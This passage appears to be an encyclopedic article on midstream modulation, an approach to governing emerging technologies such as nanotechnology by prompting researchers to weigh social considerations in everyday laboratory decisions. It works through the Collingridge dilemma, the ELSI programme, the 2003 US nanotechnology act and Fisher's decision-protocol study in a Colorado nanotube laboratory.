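# Midstream modulation: governing emerging technologies from within research and development

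## The problem of when to govern a new technology

Midstream modulation is an approach to governing new technologies from inside the laboratories and companies that make them. Its supporters hold that a society can influence a technology during its development by changing how researchers and engineers make everyday decisions. The name comes from *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), by science policy researcher Erik Fisher, mechanical engineer Roop Mahajan and philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham. Their proposal addressed a question that had troubled governments for decades, namely when in a technology's life anyone can usefully intervene.

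A new technology comes out of a long chain of decisions. Funders decide which lines of research to support. Researchers then decide which materials to work with, which measurements to trust and which results to follow up, and engineers decide what a product will do and how to build it. Finally, firms, regulators and buyers decide whether to adopt, alter or reject the product. Fisher and colleagues call these stages authorisation, implementation and adoption, and place them upstream, midstream and downstream. The river metaphor is only approximate, since laboratory results also affect what funders will pay for. The midstream decisions are numerous and mostly small, they look purely technical, and people outside the laboratory rarely see them.

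Governments have mostly acted at the start and end of a technology's development, through separate bodies. Some agencies promote technology, mainly by funding research, while others control it by regulating the resulting products. The Dutch scholars Arie Rip and Johan Schot called this arrangement a "two-track regime". The control track grew out of nineteenth-century campaigns for safer machinery and public health, and later out of the agencies that regulated transport, buildings, food and drugs. According to Fisher and colleagues, most of these efforts responded to harm that had already happened and were enforced by outsiders, so scientists and engineers had only to comply. Exceptions included the temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments in the mid-1970s, which came from within the scientific community, though in that case control simply replaced promotion for a while.

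The split fitted a common belief, known as the "linear model", that basic research leads more or less automatically to social benefits, and that markets, further inventions, cultural adaptation or later regulation will correct any problems. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, point out that people who accept this model see little reason to consider social effects during the research itself.

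### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, gave the standard statement of this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage reproduced in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he argued that people can still control a technology in its early stages, but "not enough can be known" then about the harm it may do to society to justify restricting its development. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

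The first half of the dilemma is a problem of information and the second a problem of power. Many retellings overstate both. People may well have suspicions about a young technology, but they lack knowledge good enough to justify restricting it. Late control is expensive but not impossible. The two halves make a dilemma because widespread use both reveals a technology's effects and entrenches it, so an authority that waits for better evidence loses some of its control in the meantime.

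The Internet illustrates the information half of Collingridge's dilemma. When it was a small research network, its designers could have changed it fairly easily, but they had no mass public whose behaviour they could study. *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns* (InternetNews, 2003) quotes a speaker at a US congressional hearing who said that nobody had examined the social and legal questions raised by the Internet and molecular genetics at the start, and that the results included disputes over privacy and intellectual property. The speaker called these missed opportunities. This view is more hopeful than Collingridge's because it assumes that somebody could have foreseen the questions, but it is doubtful how much the early engineers could have learned about privacy on a network that billions of people would one day use.

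Leaded petrol illustrates the power half of the problem almost in isolation, because experts foresaw the harm at the beginning and foresight alone was not enough to stop the fuel. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that many experts spoke of the likely damage to health in 1925, at a one-day "trial" of the fuel in the United States. Companies sold it anyway, and it spread to the rest of the world. The gradual phase-out began only in the 1970s. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, some sixty years after the warnings, and the European phase-out that began under an international protocol of 1998 ran until 2005.

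### Earlier remedies

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct after a mistake. Governments mostly tried to get better information, or a wider range of opinion, at an earlier stage.

Technology assessment, which began in the United States in the 1960s, is the oldest of these approaches. Analysts study a technology's likely social, ethical and environmental effects and report to the people who decide on funding and law. The best-known assessment body, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, produced forecasts meant to help legislators choose which technologies to fund and how to regulate them. This improved on purely reactive regulation because early decisions could take later effects into account. Its weakness was the forecasting. Fisher and colleagues cite the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who considered predictive certainty an illusion, partly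 because technologies come in interacting groups that affect society in many ways at once. Rip objected to the assumption behind the forecasts that a finished technology has an "impact" on society and policymakers then repair the damage. This assumption overlooks the research, during which the technology is still changing. Dutch practitioners responded with constructive technology assessment, which involves more kinds of participants and tries to influence design decisions as well as parliamentary ones. Midstream modulation draws substantially on this approach.

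The Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA between 1990 and 2003, funded research on its own effects on society. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health, announced in October 1988 that part of the budget would go to this research. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the history of the resulting programme, known as ELSI. It started with 3 per cent of the genome centre's budget and reached 5 per cent in 1991, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, the programme had spent more than $58 million. It funded work on genetic privacy, discrimination by insurers and employers, and when doctors should begin to use new genetic tests, and it was also supposed to develop policy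 options.

ELSI had no control over either the science or the policy. Thomas Murray, a member of its working group, wrote in 1992 that the group was not a regulatory agency and had no power to exercise control in the public interest. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, quotes Murray's warning alongside another observer's fear that scientists would regard the programme as a politically necessary appendage to the real work. Its independence was also in doubt. Lori Andrews, who chaired the working group, resigned in February 1996 over what Andrews described as the genome centre's interference in the group's budget and public positions, and the remaining members resigned after an outside review at the end of that year. The anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett later made the harsher charge that the project's funders had supported ELSI on condition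 that it stay downstream of the science.

Myskja, Nydal and Myhr (2014) dispute much of this criticism in *We have never been ELSI researchers*. They find little documentation for the common complaint that ELSI scholars chose comfortable questions, and they think one could equally describe the programme's founders as pioneers of collaboration between scientists and humanists. This is a fair defence of the scholarship, but it does not answer Murray's point that the programme, however good its studies were, had no authority to require a sequencing laboratory to do anything differently.

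By the early 2000s reformers, especially in Britain, were turning to "upstream engagement", which meant bringing citizens into discussion with scientists and policymakers before a technology had gained momentum. Denmark had done something similar since the 1980s in its consensus conferences, where a panel of lay people questions experts and then writes recommendations. In Britain, a House of Lords report of 2000 had acknowledged public distrust of scientific institutions after a series of controversies, and officials were losing faith in the older idea that people object to new technologies because nobody has explained the benefits. Some supporters of engagement feared that losing public trust would endanger research funding and sales, while others wanted to spread power over technological choices more widely.

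Critics found that public engagement was often poorly connected to the decisions that shape a technology. Genus and Stirling report the complaint that such exercises stayed marginal while the important commitments were made elsewhere, often even earlier, and that forums whose organisers choose the participants tend to reinforce decisions instead of questioning them. Fisher and colleagues saw a further difficulty in that scientists must apply what they learn from the public later, during work from which the public is largely absent. A citizens' panel might tell a chemist that people worry about breathing in tiny particles, but it cannot tell the chemist which of two coatings to try next. Engineers are also trained to leave out wider considerations so that their problems remain manageable.

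### The nanotechnology act of 2003

These disputes were still fresh when the US Congress took up nanotechnology, the study and manipulation of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can show properties they lack in bulk. Fisher and Mahajan describe Congress as under pressure from two sides. The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, expected an economic impact of more than $1 trillion by 2015. At least 30 countries had started their own programmes, and annual US federal spending had risen from $116 million in 1997 to $770 million in 2003. Meanwhile, critics were asking whether nanotechnology would be the next asbestos, and policymakers had the examples of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where public resistance had cost the industries a great deal of money.

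The U.S. Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Public Law 108-153) in 2003 in response to both pressures. The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four fiscal years and set out eleven programme activities. One was to accelerate private companies' use of nanotechnology. Another was to ensure that "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" were considered during development. Congress expressly included the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence beyond human capacity among these concerns.

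Congress listed four ways of doing this. Two resembled ELSI: a research programme on societal concerns, and related activities at the new nanotechnology centres. A third, public discussion through citizens' panels and similar events, was in effect upstream engagement. The fourth was to integrate research on societal concerns with technical research and development, "insofar as possible". Fisher and Mahajan knew of no earlier federal technology programme that had combined the study of societal issues with the detailed technical work of development.

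The House Committee on Science gave the clearest statement of the purpose of integration in its report on the House version of the bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). The committee stressed that the results of environmental, societal and ethical research should influence the direction of ongoing nanotechnology research and development, a statement the act itself does not repeat. In the same passage it compared the planned programme to ELSI, an odd model for that purpose. A month earlier the political theorist Langdon Winner, with ELSI in mind, had warned the committee against setting up a nano-ethics programme with no connection to research or policy. The committee also voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least 5 per cent of the money for societal research. Critics could take that vote as a sign that Congress was not very serious about integration,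 although the president's science adviser, John Marburger, called the societal provisions "heavy machinery" on the day the act became law.

Neither the committee nor Congress explained how societal research was to change laboratory work. As Fisher and Mahajan observed, the words "considered during" leave open who does the considering, how, to what end and with what authority. For oversight, Congress required annual figures on spending for the societal activities, an advisory panel to judge whether the programme was addressing societal concerns adequately, and an outside review every three years, but a laboratory director could have read all of these reports without learning which decisions to change. Fisher and colleagues found little in existing policy or social research that showed how scientists and engineers might bring societal considerations into their technical work, and they proposed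 midstream modulation as a way to do it.

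## What "midstream" and "modulation" mean

"Midstream" extends the metaphor behind "upstream engagement" and refers to a stage in the making of a technology. "Modulation" comes from Dutch research on technology assessment and refers to a way of acting on the technology. Either can occur without the other. A government that adjusts a subsidy may be modulating a market downstream, and a company that abandons a half-finished project acts midstream without modulating anything.

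### Midstream

Fisher and colleagues treat the making of a technology as one very large decision shared by many people and organisations. At successive stages, they decide what research to authorise, how to carry it out, and whether to adopt, modify or reject the resulting products. The midstream is the second of these stages. It includes scientific research, engineering research, product design and product development, which are distinct activities but often happen at the same time.

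The 2006 paper nests the questions, so that every stage contains smaller what, how and whether decisions of its own. Without this nesting, the scheme would leave researchers with little to decide, since funders would set their goals and buyers would judge their results. A funding agency decides which fields to support, how to run the competition and whether to sign each award. Researchers at the laboratory bench make the same three kinds of decision. Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, describes twelve weeks spent alongside doctoral students at the biotechnology department of Delft University of Technology in 2008. One of them was altering a micro-organism by adding a gene from another species. Such a student has to choose which gene to add, how to insert it and whether to keep working with the resulting strain. A funder who approves a project on industrial microbes leaves all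 of these questions open.

Nesting also makes the labels relative. A chemist who supplies a coating to a paint manufacturer sees the manufacturer's choice as adoption, but for the manufacturer, trying out coatings is part of product development. Anyone who calls a decision "midstream" therefore has to say whose work they mean. Fisher and colleagues take the position of scientists and engineers, for whom "upstream" means budgets, agendas and research priorities. Supporters of upstream engagement had taken the position of the public, who receive the finished products and see the laboratory itself as upstream.

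A stream flows one way, which makes it an awkward image for Fisher and colleagues, who reject the linear model. They agree with critics who object to the model's sharp line between basic and applied research, and to the belief that funding basic research is both necessary and sufficient for good results. Applied work leads back to basic questions, and social influences act throughout. They concede that even a more realistic stream, with eddies, back currents and eroding banks, would not describe these relationships accurately.

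They keep the metaphor because it shows that funding is one of the main influences on research and that the products of research contribute to what happens to their users. A diagram in which everything affected everything else equally would not show this. Their own diagram has a main direction of flow, with arrows running back against it. They have dropped the linear model's claim that benefits follow inevitably and kept only a rough order of dependence.

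In the 2006 scheme, the stages are also overlapping functions rather than strictly successive periods, so engineers can be doing midstream work on a product that customers already own. Readers who take "midstream" to mean the middle years of a technology's life will misclassify such cases.

Fisher and colleagues single out the midstream because they expect influence there to be more concrete than upstream and more flexible than downstream. As research proceeds, results come in, obstacles appear, possible uses become more specific and researchers revise their aims. Researchers can then see more of what the technology will be than the funder could, and they are less committed to one version of it than its eventual makers and users will be. Intervening at this stage eases the Collingridge dilemma but does not remove it, because early-stage researchers may still know very little about eventual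 uses. The 2006 paper grants that opportunities to change a technology's course may be few, especially before design begins. Physical limits, money, available expertise and institutional interests reduce them further.

### Modulation

A radio transmitter modulates a carrier wave that is already running, varying its strength or frequency to match a sound. Schot and Rip (1997) used the word in a similar sense for technology in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*. They wrote that constructive technology assessment, the Dutch effort to widen participation in design, implies modulating developments already under way, and they identified three general strategies. In technology forcing, an authority typically sets a demanding standard and leaves industry to find a way to meet it. Strategic niche management gives a new technology a protected setting where makers and users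 can learn from it. The third strategy provides "loci for alignment", places where the various parties can adjust their plans to one another.

Rip later defended this indirect method on the grounds that science and technology have dynamics that are partly independent of anyone's intentions. Laboratories, firms and users respond to one another, their commitments accumulate, and some choices become hard to reverse. An order from above may then achieve nothing, or the opposite of what was intended. In a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, Rip concluded that "modulation of ongoing processes rather than forceful shaping is the enlightened approach". The idea had reached Dutch climate policy by 2001, when *Modulation of Sociotechnical Change as Climate Change Challange*, the report of a research project meant to produce recommendations for national policy, also held that technological change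 follows its own dynamics.

In this Dutch work, the modulator was often someone other than the researcher. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, lists the parties to a technology as those who develop it, those who experience its effects and those who regulate it. He adds a "meta-actor" who facilitates and modulates their dealings with one another. This could be a government agency, a consumer organisation or a company department that works with users.

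Fisher and colleagues moved the task into the laboratory. They define midstream modulation as altering research and development activities in accordance with existing constraints and dynamics and also with broader societal goals, considerations or influences. Scientists and engineers make the alterations themselves, ideally with help from others, and must take both the constraints and the societal considerations into account. A chemist who proposes a cleaner process that the laboratory lacks the equipment and money to attempt has ignored the existing constraints, while one who considers only equipment and money has left out the societal considerations, at least as far as the chemist is aware.

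Engineers were already doing something like this. In "design for the environment", for example, a team makes environmental performance one of its aims from the beginning, alongside cost and strength. Fisher and colleagues give examples ranging from one person's choices to arrangements across a whole field. They distinguish methods that open up new options from methods that close down research by adding constraints. An extra requirement in a specification usually narrows the engineer's choices, while imagining a desirable version of the product and working back to the present may reveal an option nobody had considered.

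### De facto, reflexive and deliberate modulation

Social influences affect research whether or not anyone notices them. Fisher and colleagues call this de facto modulation and propose starting from it, because researchers know their own practice better than they know anything an outsider could introduce. Once researchers recognise the influences, the modulation becomes reflexive. It may then become "goal-directed", the 2006 term for what later studies usually call "deliberate".

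The Delft student's choice of gene shows how the kinds of modulation differ. A human gene and a mouse gene both had the characteristics he needed. He and his supervisors discussed technical matters, such as how selectively the gene's product would bind to its target, how original the work would be, and whether a suitable plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries a gene into a cell) was available. They did not discuss whether putting a human gene into a microbe was acceptable. The student chose the mouse gene, partly because it seemed safer to him. This was de facto modulation, because a moral reservation and some concern about appearances influenced a choice that everyone involved treated as technical.

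During one of their regular conversations about research decisions, Schuurbiers then asked why a gene's origin should matter if a laboratory can synthesise the same sequence. The student replied that his concern was partly about image and partly ethical, because the DNA still came from a person. He said he would have minded less about DNA synthesised to match the human sequence. He later remarked that he had thought about the matter subconsciously but never carefully. The modulation was now reflexive, because he still had the same reservation but was aware of it and of how it had affected his decision. Fisher and colleagues call this attention to the processes one works within, and to one's own part in them, "reflexive awareness".

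Schuurbiers reports no change in the experiment, so the last step is hypothetical. The modulation would have become deliberate if the student had gone back to his supervisors and made the gene's origin one of the criteria. He might then have ordered synthetic DNA based on the human sequence, an option his own answer had suggested, or kept the mouse gene, this time for a reason he was prepared to defend.

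Definitions differ over that second possibility. If deliberate modulation means using a social consideration on purpose, keeping the mouse gene qualifies. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, instead define it as an observable change in practice, which would exclude keeping the mouse gene. One of their examples fits this definition poorly. A researcher who had regarded public engagement as a drain on laboratory time came to see it as a way of earning trust, and in the twelfth week of the study resolved to present results at the institute's open science day. They classify this as deliberate modulation, although it was only a plan at that point. A visible change is better evidence because an observer can check it, but it is a poor definition because it excludes researchers who consider the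 matter properly and decide to carry on.

*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011) further distinguishes "deliberate" decisions, which aim at a goal, from "deliberative" ones, which follow a better procedure. The report covers the Socio-Technical Integration Research programme, which places social scientists and humanists in laboratories. In one case, a researcher made both kinds of decision after a conversation about how the laboratory disposed of nanomaterials. The researcher stopped throwing them into the municipal waste, a deliberate change, and called a meeting to determine whether the group should treat them as hazardous, a deliberative one. The group could not settle the question, and the researcher said the whole dialogue might have been a waste of time.

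Deliberate modulation can end inconclusively or serve bad purposes. For example, an engineer who makes a device harder to repair so that customers will buy a new one is deliberately responding to a commercial consideration. The word "modulation" doesn't exclude this, and Schot and Rip warned that the phrase is empty unless someone specifies the goals.

Reflexive modulation also does not quite fit the definition of midstream modulation as an alteration of research, because a person can become aware of an influence and alter nothing. Fisher and colleagues accept that greater awareness may not clearly lead people to do things differently, but they call awareness a logical precondition for doing so. It is a precondition only for changes that researchers make on purpose. A safety rule can change what people do without their reflecting on it, and de facto influences change research all the time.

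Many researchers do not think of themselves as making decisions, so awareness often has to start earlier than the Delft example suggests. When the political scientist Shannon Conley started work in a genetics laboratory, its director told her, "We don't really make decisions around here", and the scientists at the bench said much the same. Fisher and Guston report that visiting scholars generally encountered this attitude at the start of their studies. One of Conley's participants later stopped mid-conversation to exclaim that something really was a decision. People who believe that the data or the equipment determine their next step have no reason to ask what else might be influencing it.

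### A description and a programme

"Midstream modulation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Schuurbiers notes in a footnote that it can refer to the ongoing work of laboratory practitioners or to a framework for collaboration between them and outside scholars. In the first sense, it occurs in every laboratory, with or without a social scientist. In the second, it is an organised programme in which a visiting scholar holds regular conversations with practitioners in the hope of changing something. Schuurbiers suggests calling the collaboration "socio-technical integration" and keeping "midstream modulation" for the practitioners' own work, but the literature does not keep to this distinction. The chapter *Socio-technical Integration Research* (2013) describes midstream modulation as a framework for relating changes in research to changes in practitioners' awareness, and then as a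 means of enhancing what those practitioners can do.

The two senses call for different evidence. The student's unease about human DNA supports the description because it shows a social consideration influencing a technical choice. It does not show that talking about the unease improved the research or its consequences, which the programme has to establish. Supporters can mistake the fact that laboratory decisions are already social for evidence that an intervention in them will succeed, while critics can treat a disappointing visit as proof that the decisions were purely technical.

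Observation and intervention are nevertheless hard to separate in practice, because asking researchers every week why they are doing something influences what they do next. A summary of an early study by Fisher and Mahajan, *nanotechnology and society*, describes an "embedded humanist" who spent twelve weeks with three graduate engineering researchers. The humanist wanted only to make them aware that they could change their own decisions, not to change those decisions for them. One of the three changed several decisions anyway.

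Practitioners of the programme also differ about how much they should try to influence researchers. Schuurbiers explicitly held that researchers have a moral obligation to reflect on their research, and tried to widen the range of things they considered without deciding beforehand what they should conclude. Yaddanapudi and colleagues use a fixed set of questions to keep the visitor's own values out of the conversation, and allow only follow-ups that do not encourage a particular preference. Both studies count as midstream modulation in the programme sense, although a researcher might experience them quite differently.

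### What counts as midstream modulation

Fisher and colleagues give no formal test, but one follows from their definitions. An event counts as midstream modulation if it meets these conditions:

1. It affects how people carry out research or development, including the reasons on which they base their decisions.
2. The work continues, and the people doing it have some real choice about how.
3. A social consideration makes a difference to what they decide or to how they decide it.

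Money, reputation and rivalry affect nearly all laboratory decisions, so almost any of them passes this test in the de facto sense. That is acceptable in a description, but it would mean the programme could be credited with everything. For the programme, the last condition must also require somebody doing the work to recognise the consideration.

An ethics clause in a research grant is an upstream act, because a funder writes it as a condition of authorising the work. The clause may require midstream modulation, as the US nanotechnology act did in general terms, but whether modulation occurs depends on what the laboratory does next. A biologist who adds a paragraph on social benefits to the application and then runs the experiment exactly as planned has not modulated the research. Suppose that a chemistry group, prompted by the same clause, compares two solvents and accepts a slower reaction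 in order to use the less toxic one. This counts as modulation, since Fisher and colleagues allow its goals to come from outside the laboratory. If the clause had named the solvent, the chemists would only have been complying, because they would have had no choice to make. The doctoral students in Schuurbiers's study said that neither their ethics courses nor funders' ethical requirements had previously led them to this kind of reflection. They were a handful of people at two universities, but their remarks suggest that such clauses can easily leave laboratory work unchanged.

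The voluntary pause in recombinant DNA research is a harder case, because the scientists imposed it on themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. In July 1974 a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and others that used DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar in California concluded that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed facilities and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

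The pause came from within research, and concern for public safety motivated it. But it fails the second condition because the experiments in question stopped, and researchers who respected the request could not change the method and proceed. Because stages are nested, the pause can also be described as adjusting a process already under way at the level of the field, since molecular biology as a whole carried on in 1974 and left out only a few experiments. But the letter concerned those particular experiments, and for them it was a voluntary moratorium.

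The weakened bacteria are a better example than the pause. They let biologists study the same scientific question in a different way to protect people outside the laboratory. A researcher who chose to use such a strain was modulating the research. Once the guidelines made containment a condition of federal funding, using the strain became largely compliance, even though the lab work looked the same.

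A firm's internal decision not to release a product also comes from within, but it is not midstream modulation, because it only settles whether to adopt a finished result. Another case from the STIR programme shows the difference. Fisher and Guston describe a researcher who was investigating whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to the plates. Tests of the wet part of the cycle had found no particles sticking. The researcher then tested the dry part, a possibility that had come up in an earlier conversation with the visiting scholar Paul Ellwood, and the new tests were far more revealing. This change in the direction of the research meets all the conditions for midstream modulation. If a manufacturer saw worrying results of this kind and decided not to sell the detergent, its managers would be exercising a veto without changing the chemists' work, even if they did so before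 any customer had seen the product.

The answer changes if the managers send the detergent back to the chemists and ask for particles that rinse off, because development then continues in an altered form. It also changes if the chemists drop one type of particle halfway through and go on with another, since this is one of the smaller "whether" decisions in the midstream. A defender of the broader reading could argue that even an outright cancellation may redirect a company's research as a whole, but showing this would require evidence of what the chemists worked on afterwards.

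If the residue is discovered after the detergent goes on sale, fixing the problem can still be midstream modulation, because the stages are defined by the kind of work being done, not by when it happens. Chemists who reformulate the product in response to customers' worries are doing development work, and they have choices about how to do it. A new label telling people to rinse their plates twice would not qualify, since it changes only how people use the product. If a regulator sets a maximum for the residue, the limit is risk regulation, but the chemists' choice among ways of meeting it may still be midstream modulation if they also weigh other effects, such as what each substitute would do to rivers. Once the detergent is on sale, however, the firm has a factory, suppliers and customers for the old formula, and people have already eaten from plates with residue on them.

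## How modulation is done in a laboratory

Fisher developed the method during a 33-month study in the Thermal and Nanotechnology Laboratory at the University of Colorado, Boulder. His two advisers on the project were Mahajan, who directed the laboratory, and Mitcham, so the three people who named midstream modulation also ran its first trial. Fisher spent most of the study observing and interviewing the laboratory's engineers. The twelve weeks he spent with three graduate researchers in 2006 became the model for later studies.

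According to the summary in *nanotechnology and society*, Fisher's study dealt with the nature of engineering decisions and researchers' ability to adjust them, more than with any particular societal worry. In *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*, a poster from April 2006, Fisher reasoned that an engineering decision is potentially a policy decision if the results of the research have social implications. Goals drive the decision, while constraints and the available alternatives limit it. Someone who wants a societal concern to count can therefore add it as a further constraint or help the engineer see more alternatives. Fisher planned to do both and to check how this affected the research.

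### What the engineers thought at the start

Fisher (2008), in *Laboratory Engagements*, reports finding no evidence that the engineers discussed the wider aspects of their work, including its risks, with people from outside the field before the collaboration. He found no such discussion in how they set priorities, wrote proposals, designed and ran experiments, interpreted results or assessed doctoral research.

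The graduate researchers had a good deal of freedom. So much about the materials was unknown that they worked largely by trial and error. They were responsible for their own research and took part in the group's meetings. But when Fisher interviewed them, they said that considering societal concerns was the group leader's responsibility, which implied that somebody else would deal with them before the research began. They could easily name possible benefits of their work but had trouble naming harms. Fisher acknowledged that it was possibly too early in the research to identify any harms, which is the information half of the Collingridge dilemma on the scale of one laboratory.

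Some of them resisted when the collaboration began. Fisher quotes the objections "it's not our job" and "Others will decide". A third was "It will only make us safer", presumably because the speaker saw safety as a side issue to the research. The first two objections are partly right, since a doctoral student does not set a funding agency's budget or approve a product for sale. But the students often chose the chemicals for experiments in this laboratory, which no funder or regulator was going to do.

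### The decision protocol

Fisher and Guston describe the routine of the visiting, or "embedded", scholar as a cycle. The scholar watches how researchers reach their decisions, tells them what those decisions look like to an observer, and then keeps watching to see whether the decisions change. The scholar disturbs the researchers on purpose, though only by describing and asking, whereas an observer in a more traditional ethnography would try not to disturb the people under study.

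The main tool for this is the decision protocol, a short set of questions that scholar and researcher work through together. Fisher's version of April 2006 had five steps: identify a decision, identify the possible alternatives, identify the considerations driving it, write down the decision and the reasons for it, and go back over the steps as necessary. The later version has four parts, which the scholar lays out as a grid of two rows and two columns. In plain words, the scholar asks:

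- **Opportunity:** What do you have to decide in the near future? The answer also shows how the researcher frames the problem.
- **Considerations:** What do you need to take into account? This covers anything that limits the researcher or helps, including equipment, money, deadlines, a supervisor's wishes and personal values.
- **Alternatives:** What else could you do? Only options that the researcher can actually see count here, so the list may be very short at first.
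- **Outcomes:** Which option will you probably take, and what is likely to follow from it?

Fisher counted any commitment to a course of action as a decision, including many steps that researchers would have called routine. The boundaries between the four parts are loose. A shortage of furnace time, for example, might be the problem to solve or one of the factors in solving it, and the "considerations" part can include anything from laboratory politics to the national funding system. Fisher accepted this imprecision because he wanted a tool that engineers would use.

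None of the four questions mentions ethics or society. According to the final report of the STIR programme, which later took up the protocol, scholars started from decision points in the research rather than from ethical topics chosen in advance (the report is reproduced by the grants database Grantome). They talked with researchers about goals, current problems, what the researchers could do differently and whom the work might affect. This lets scholars start a conversation with a researcher who believes ethics is someone else's job, because that researcher can still explain why one experiment is more promising than another. The drawback is that if the researcher never raises a particular danger, and the scholar may not suggest it, they can fill in the grid every week without discussing it.

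The protocol is designed to be repeated. As Fisher noted, university engineers often make decisions in stages, with several people involved, so the protocol has to work at different scales and let them reopen a question. A single session would mostly record what the researcher already thinks. In later sessions, the scholar can ask about the same decision again after an experiment has failed or a new material has become available, and compare the answers.

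### Ferrocene and ferrofluid

The best-known result of the Colorado study concerns the catalyst a doctoral researcher used to grow carbon nanotubes, which are hollow cylinders of carbon far thinner than a hair. Researchers commonly make nanotubes by passing a carbon-containing vapour through a hot furnace, where the tubes grow from tiny particles of a metal catalyst such as iron. The experimenter has to get the catalyst to the place where the tubes should grow, which was difficult in this case because the researcher wanted to grow them inside a fibre.

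The usual source of iron in this work was ferrocene, a powder that vaporises when heated and then breaks down to release iron particles. The researcher called it "messy", perhaps because the vapour can leave residue around the apparatus. In the early conversations the researcher could not think of another catalyst. Later, the researcher mentioned ferrofluid, a liquid containing very fine magnetic particles, usually of iron oxide, and remarked that "then we wouldn't need to use Ferrocene". The table shows the protocol filled in with the answers that Fisher recorded.

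| Part of the protocol | The researcher's answers |
|---|---|
| Opportunity | "Can we grow tubes in a fiber?" |
| Considerations | No known application, but "Why not try it and see"; the fibre's properties and prohibitive size; the experimental procedure; ferrocene is "messy" |
| Alternatives | At first only ferrocene; later "Maybe ferrofluid" |
| Outcomes | Ferrocene: a "failed experiment". Ferrofluid: "Now it's actually turning out to be something" |

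Calling ferrocene "messy" would probably have changed nothing by itself. Researchers put up with unpleasant materials all the time, and they can't act on a complaint about a catalyst if they know of no alternative. The researcher could just as easily have passed over ferrofluid if ferrocene had seemed fine. Repeated use of the protocol brought the complaint and the alternative together. Fisher and Guston later described this as a more general pattern. Over a series of sessions, researchers tend to mention more considerations, of more kinds, and to see more alternatives. Occasionally a consideration and an alternative combine to change a researcher's decision.

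The researcher replaced ferrocene with ferrofluid, altered the experimental setup, changed the disposal method and wrote safety rules. This was a complete sequence from de facto to deliberate modulation, because a background annoyance with ferrocene became a recognised consideration and then a reason to act.

The new catalyst also worked. Fisher reproduces the abstract of a doctoral dissertation dated 29 August 2007, which reports carbon nanostructures grown on quartz with ferrofluid as the catalyst. By varying how the catalyst was deposited, the researcher obtained nanotubes 30 to 70 nanometres in diameter and up to several micrometres long. The nanotubes also grew inside quartz tubes and fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres, so the answer to the original question was yes. The abstract proposes uses in heat detectors, thermal coatings and the transport of fluids. Fisher concluded that the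 discussions had salvaged a research project. The dissertation provides evidence independent of the interviews, and it shows that the change of catalyst lasted beyond the twelve weeks.

### How much the catalyst example proves

All four changes in practice came from the same researcher, the only one of the three to change any practice related to the environment, health or safety. Fisher reports increased reflexive awareness in all three, one of whom came to see that the project "could have been a whole different thing". Two went from resisting the conversations to supporting them. The Colorado study therefore offers one case of deliberate modulation with several parts, and two cases in which researchers thought differently but did not change their environmental, health or safety practices.

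Even in the successful case, it is hard to say how much the conversations contributed. A researcher whose experiment has failed already has a reason to look for another catalyst, and a colleague might eventually have suggested ferrofluid. Some of the other changes could have followed from the first, since a liquid catalyst may need different equipment and disposal. The safety rules are harder to explain this way because growing nanotubes does not require them. They are probably the clearest sign that the discussions affected the researcher's priorities as well as the technical plan. Fisher had no second laboratory where similar students did similar work without him, so there is no way to check.

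It is also unclear how much safer the laboratory became. Fisher classes the changes under environment, health and safety, but gives no measurements of what the researcher breathed in or threw away before or after the changes. Calling ferrofluid safer is reasonable given the researcher's complaint about ferrocene, but it remains a judgement.

The larger limit is that the safer option was also the more productive one. Ferrocene was messy and had failed, while ferrofluid was cleaner and grew nanotubes. A researcher who cared only about finishing the dissertation would have chosen the same catalyst as one who cared only about safety, so the example doesn't show what happens when the two aims conflict. If ferrocene had worked and ferrofluid had produced nothing, the researcher would have had to choose between a worse dissertation and a dirtier laboratory. Fisher had no authority over that choice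 and could only have asked about it again.

Supporters have a good reply to part of this. Fisher quotes Pierre-Benoît Joly and Rip, who wrote in *Nature* in 2007 that midstream modulation can yield research options "not previously considered". On this view, safety and productivity agreed because the method works by finding options that serve both. They had seemed to conflict only because the researcher knew of a single catalyst. This is plausible, and engineers can think of similar cases, but one example cannot show how often such options exist, and the argument does not apply where there are none. The Colorado case supports Fisher's 2006 hypothesis that the method would not significantly compromise research progress, but in that case progress had already stopped.

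The changes also cleaned up the researcher's own workspace, so the researcher was one of the people who benefited. The nanotechnology act of 2003 called for attention to a much wider range of concerns, including ethical and legal ones, and a new disposal method is little evidence of whether the same conversations would lead an engineer to reconsider who might use a heat detector, or for what. But Fisher was testing whether an engineer could bring any such concern into technical work without harming the work, and it made sense to begin with a concern the engineer already had.

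### The twelve-week format

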